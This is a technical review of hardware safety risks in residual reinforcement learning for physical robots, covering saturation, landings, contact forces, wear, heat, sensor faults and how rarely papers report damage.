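Failure at the edge is gradual. With the full-strength motor and the opposing residual, a joint at 0.6 moves to 0.61, 0.621 and 0.633 over the next three steps, and passes 1 only at the seventeenth. Until then, the base controller could still bring it back if the program switched the residual off. The clearest warning is a base command that stays at its maximum for many steps.

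The result also depends on whether the program caps the command before or after adding the residual. At an error of 0.6, the base command is −0.36, and the small opposing residual brings the sum to −0.31. If the program caps this sum, the motor still delivers −0.1, so the residual does no harm there, but the learner gets no information from it.

In standard control theory, capping commands restricts recovery. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025) guarantees convergence under such a cap only inside a calculated region. *Unit-Vector Control Design under Saturating Actuators* (2025) shows how to enlarge the region where convergence can be guaranteed for one type of controller, without requiring its commands to stay below the cap.

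Learned policies can also use their full allowance. In *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025), a learned policy adjusted the settings of a simulated walking robot's predictive controller. The policy often ended up choosing the extremes of its range most of the time, until the researchers changed the training loss. It is therefore reasonable to calculate a bound for the worst allowed correction.

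A robot may also be able to continue its task after it has lost the ability to stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a "safe-stoppable envelope" as the set of states from which a fallback controller can bring a humanoid to a stable posture without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation. The paper trains a monitor to recognise these states, testing mostly where the monitor is least certain, and demonstrates it on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. A residual that makes a robot walk faster could take it outside this envelope while every step still looks successful. This is an inference, which an experimenter could check by running such a monitor during training.

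### Footfalls and other sudden changes

The method that let Leo squat for hours without falling did not carry over to walking. Koryakovskiy explains that walking has *hybrid dynamics*, meaning the robot's equations of motion change abruptly. During a squat, both feet stay on the plate, so the same equations apply throughout. During a step, one leg swings freely until it lands, when its foot stops almost instantly and the leg starts to carry weight. The moment of landing depends on the motor commands, so a predictive controller has to plan the commands and the timing together. In 2018, Koryakovskiy knew of no predictive controller of this kind that could plan both while the robot was moving.

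A small exploratory push can upset this timing. Suppose a foot is 1 centimetre above the floor and descending at 0.5 metres per second, so it should land after 20 milliseconds. If exploration slows it to 0.4 metres per second, it should land after 25 milliseconds. A controller with a fixed schedule still starts pushing at 20 milliseconds, before the foot has reached the floor, which drives the foot down harder. Leo's controller acted every 33 milliseconds, too slowly to detect the delay before the foot landed.

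Predictive controllers for walking have improved since then. Jeon and colleagues added a residual policy to one for the MIT Humanoid, and the controller for the simulated biped described above replanned a hundred times a second. Both policies learned in simulation, so these results do not show that a predictive controller would protect a physical robot while it explores. If it does not, the likely signs are falls and force peaks that cluster around landings.

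One remedy is to restrict the landing itself. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), which describes a jumping bicycle robot, ends a training episode if a wheel lands too fast, the motors' total mechanical power is too high, or a joint reaches its limit. The limits start loose and tighten as the policy improves, so that they do not block early learning. This order suits a simulator, but on a physical robot it would allow the hardest landings when the policy is worst.

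Koryakovskiy's alternative for walking was a *difference model*. A network learns how the robot's behavior differs from a simplified simulator's, a new policy trains in the corrected simulator, and the policy then runs on the robot to collect more data. This method can cope with sudden contacts, but Koryakovskiy considers it riskier than learning on top of a predictive controller, because nothing restricts exploration and the network's predictions can be arbitrary where it has no data. The tests of this method also used a simulated Leo.

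### Loose objects and people

A controller that stabilises a robot arm does not stabilise the objects the arm touches. In Johannink and colleagues' block-assembly method, the base controller receives only the robot's state, while the residual policy also receives the state of the objects. Their equations leave out any effect of the blocks on the robot, which is a reasonable approximation for a heavy arm and light parts. The base controller can therefore knock over a block without registering an error.

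The arm's force measurements did not help much either. The blocks were too light and slid too easily for the arm to measure sideways contact forces, so the learner received only the vertical force and relied on cameras for the rest. It could discover the penalty for tilting a block only by tilting one, as a walking robot learns about falls by falling. The paper does not report how many blocks fell during training.

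Dropping a glass can do damage that dropping a wooden block does not. Balaji and colleagues offer one way to teach robots about such damage in simulation. Each of their 32 household tasks has both a harmful shortcut and a harmless solution, and a designer can penalise damage in the reward, show it to the learner, or end the attempt when it occurs. When they transferred some of the resulting policies to a real robot, it also behaved more safely.

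Excessive force is another harm that a base policy may not measure. *PAC-ACT* (2026) tested three imitation-trained policies that worked from camera images and joint positions. In one contact task, one policy exceeded the 60-newton safety limit in 56% of attempts and another did so in 88%. For the third policy, ACT, the paper reports that 20% of attempts exceeded the limit and that the median peak force was 105 newtons. These figures cannot both be right, because a median above the limit means that at least half the attempts exceeded it. After further training with a force penalty in the reward, 6% of attempts exceeded the limit.

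Disturbance rejection can endanger people because the controller responds to a trapped hand as it would to any other position error. Suppose an arm's controller pushes back with 1 newton for every millimetre of error. If a person blocks the arm 5 centimetres from its target, the arm pushes with 50 newtons, and an integral term makes the push grow for as long as the person stays there. This example is inferred from the control formula and is not a reported accident in residual learning.

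Protection for people therefore has to come from a separate system that the learner cannot override. *Physical AI* describes two standards for this. ISO/TS 15066 specifies monitored stops while an operator is present. IEC 60204-1 generally requires an emergency stop to cut the power, either at once or after bringing the machine to rest, except where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard. Daneshmand and colleagues also state that their recovery method does not replace hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision, emergency stops or formal validation.

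### Wear and heat within the position limits

A robot can stay within every position limit and still wear out. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2-kilogram four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, without a base controller. Its design stops the legs from hitting each other, but during development the tips of its feet wore down, a hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked under accumulated stress, and the plastic gears in a cheaper motor wore out. In one training run a leg broke off, possibly because a missing screw had changed how the load was distributed. The repair took less than ten minutes because the legs are 3D-printed.

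Stronger parts help, but the next-weakest part may then fail. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a robot that learns to play video games by moving a real joystick. The plastic gears in its first motors wore out after extended use. Metal gears showed no wear after several weeks of continuous use, but in one robot the plastic piece that connected a motor to the joystick mechanism broke instead.

Even a conventional controller can overheat a motor without any exploration. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a field test of the Go2-W, a four-legged robot with wheels for feet. In both October runs, the robot was using its manufacturer's controller when one hip motor heated faster than the others and the robot's thermal protection stopped it. Such stops occur at about 85 °C.

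A motor's heat grows roughly with the square of its torque. A torque that alternates between +1 and −1 averages zero and may hardly move the joint, but it heats the motor as much as a steady torque of 1. Oscillating commands like those on the squatting Leo can therefore heat the motor and wear the gears while the position error stays small.

The protection can also fail if it limits the wrong quantity. The bicycle robot's designers use mechanical power, torque multiplied by joint speed, as a stand-in for electrical current. This works while the joints are moving, but a stalled motor has zero speed and so produces no mechanical power, however much current it draws. In a later run, the Go2-W's wheels became entangled with another robot's, and its motors kept exerting torque until it came free. A limit on mechanical power could miss such a stall, but a limit on current or temperature would not.

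These cases document wear and heat in learning robots or in robots with working controllers, but not whether adding a residual makes either worse. An experimenter can test this by recording motor temperatures and torque reversals, first with the base controller alone and then with the residual. No exploration strategy in the Leo simulations reduced both falls and gear fatigue, so Koryakovskiy recommends combining several measures, including a model-based controller, smaller changes between successive actions, harder gears, flexible actuators and a penalty for moving the feet fast just before contact.

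### Wrong measurements and altered hardware

The base controller and the learner usually rely on the same sensors, so a single fault can affect both. A joint sensor that reads 5 degrees too low shifts the joint's position unnoticed, like the deliberate offset in residual feedback learning. The learner and a safety filter receive the same false reading. If the program also calculates the reward from that reading, training appears to go perfectly. This example is an inference, but *HiL-ResRL* documents a similar case on a physical arm.

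In *HiL-ResRL*, a robot arm had to insert a plug with several pins. The arm hid part of the socket from both cameras, so the images could not show whether the plug was aligned or fully inserted. A residual policy that relied on images and the arm's position succeeded in 50% of attempts, and the arm sometimes stalled or pressed too hard. Adding force measurements raised success to 93%. The force sensor helped because it did not depend on the cameras' view, which is also why an independent sensor is the best check on a suspicious measurement.

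Late measurements can also make a strong base controller swing the joint back and forth. With a delay of two steps and enough motor strength, the swings slowly grow under the command −0.6x, while the joint still settles under the weaker −0.2x. A base controller strengthened to resist exploration can therefore fail first when a computer or network slows down. Regular swings in the base command, even with the residual switched off, are a sign of this problem.

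A robot can sometimes still learn after its hardware changes. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), the experimenters buckled or broke half of a soft robot's actuators midway through training, and it learned almost as well as before. But that robot had no base controller and could bend without breaking. On a stiff robot with a residual, engineers calculated the residual's bound for the old hardware, so the bound may no longer be safe. As the table above shows, a 30% weaker motor can reduce the recoverable error by 60% if the residual opposes the base controller. After any repair, overheating or sign of weakness, the experimenter should retest the base controller before restoring the residual.

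Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest a further step for lasting faults. Once a residual has settled on a consistent correction, their program adds that correction to the base policy as a small fixed term, which frees the residual to deal with new problems. This worked in simulation. However, if the cause is a faulty sensor rather than a weak motor, this would build the sensor's error into the base policy.

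### Precautions that cost reward

A penalty for collisions may not stop a residual from cancelling a precaution such as the base controller's braking near a table. Suppose the braking adds half a second to each attempt, and the reward falls by 1 point for every second. Without braking, the arm hits the table once in 1,000 attempts, at a penalty of 100 points. Collisions then reduce the reward by an average of 0.1 points per attempt, while braking reduces it by 0.5. A learner that maximises reward will cancel the braking unless the penalty exceeds 500 points.

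Even a large enough penalty may come too late, because the learner receives it only after a collision. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a collision, the chance of completing 300 attempts without one is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Some physical training runs are about that long. The learner could therefore remove the precaution, finish training without a collision and hit the table in regular use.

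The exact numbers are invented, but the biased-controller test and the collisions in the navigation experiment of Rana and colleagues point to the same risk. Rana and colleagues also warn that letting the learner change the base controller's settings gives the learner more freedom but weakens any safety guarantee the controller had.

If the residual repeatedly opposes the base command in the same place during training while attempts get faster, it may be cancelling a precaution. An experimenter who sees this pattern can check why the base controller issues that command. If the command is a precaution, it belongs in a filter that acts after the residual is added, where the residual cannot cancel it.

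### Losing what already worked

A correction that rescues the robot in one situation can make it fall in another. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, studied this with simulated humanoids that receive a push while following a recorded motion. The base controller already recovers from many pushes. Ordinary training would change a shared network, which shifts the robot's behaviour slightly everywhere and leaves no list of what has changed. Their method instead adds separate corrections, each with a rule for when it may act:

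1. The program pushes the robot harder until it fails.
2. It searches for a correction that lets the robot recover from that push.
3. It fits a rule that recognises when to start the correction. The rule must reject every state recorded during earlier successful runs.
4. It accepts the correction only if the robot now recovers and every protected run comes out exactly as before.

Li and colleagues tested two humanoid systems with two motions each. For each motion, the program attempted two corrections, and they then applied 48 pushes that it had not trained on. They also refitted the starting rules without the protection from step 3. The last column refers to the recorded successes that the full method protects.

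| System and motion | Recoveries, base alone | With protected corrections | With unprotected corrections | Recorded successes lost without protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU humanoid, first motion | 5 | 33 | 46 | 0 of 22 |
| CMU humanoid, second motion | 22 | 38 | 42 | 2 of 21 |
| G1, first motion | 20 | 33 | 35 | 0 of 23 |
| G1, second motion | 13 | 18 | 21 | 6 of 17 |

The protected corrections added 62 recoveries in total and lost none of the base controller's successes on these pushes. Without protection, the robots recovered from 33 pushes that the protected version failed and failed 11 that it handled, so they recovered from more pushes overall. But the unprotected version failed in eight situations that the robot had already mastered, six of them with a single motion. On a physical robot, those losses may matter more than the extra recoveries, because people are likely to use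 the robot mainly in situations they believe it can handle.

A better average can hide new failures. With the first G1 motion, the first correction raised the number of recoveries from 20 to 24, but the robot now failed on one push that the base controller had handled. The second correction happened to fix this. In two repeat experiments, the program got stuck after its first correction because it may only target pushes that both the base controller and the current version fail to handle. This rule excludes any failure caused by a correction, since the base controller could handle that push.

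An experimenter should therefore keep a fixed set of situations that the base controller handles and test each one after every update. The exact replay in step 4 is possible only in a simulator that behaves identically every time. A physical robot never repeats a run exactly, so a hardware version would need a tolerance, and each test would add some wear.

### How little the papers count

It is hard to say how often residual learning damages robots, because researchers seldom report damage. The table lists five experiments that trained a residual on a physical robot.

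| Experiment | Training on the robot | What the paper reports about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Block assembly, Johannink and colleagues | About 3 hours | No count of collisions, peak forces or worn parts |
| Leo squatting, Koryakovskiy | About 7 hours in each of three runs | No falls or motor damage; gear fatigue not measured |
| ResFiT on a wheeled humanoid | 15 and 76 minutes | No count of force-limit stops |
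| Res-HIL on an arm | 20 to 45 minutes per task | No contact forces or damage figures |
| Plug insertion, *HiL-ResRL* | 1 hour per method | 15 emergency stops without human help, 2 with it |

The last row gives a rarely reported count of safety incidents, here emergency stops triggered by joint limits or excessive force. Without human help, the arm stopped about once every four minutes, even though a trained base policy was running and a scale factor reduced the residual. This is direct evidence from hardware that a base policy and a small residual may not keep a robot within its limits.

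The comparison with human help is less clear than the counts of 15 and 2 emergency stops suggest. The operator could reset the robot when it was stuck, which may have ended some dangerous situations before they triggered an automatic stop. The paper also gives no figure for the base policy alone, so it is unclear how many of the 15 stops were due to the residual. Emergency stops also don't measure damage directly, since they may have prevented it.

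Better measurements can be simple. *RoboGrade* (2026) records how often a robot closes its gripper, how far its hand travels, how long it takes, and its *contact impulse*, the force against the table and other objects added up over time. In one comparison, a policy trained on successful demonstrations had an average contact impulse of 13.4 newton-seconds per attempt, while a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations, chosen for the highest quality scores, averaged 7.2. A base policy cloned from successful but rough demonstrations may therefore be rough before residual training starts.

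Contact impulse alone is not enough to judge the risk of damage, because 10 newtons for half a second and 100 newtons for a twentieth of a second both give 5 newton-seconds, but only the second may crack a part. A useful report would also include peak force, emergency stops, motor temperatures, replaced parts and hours of operation. It would give the same figures for the base controller running alone, so that readers can tell what the learner added.
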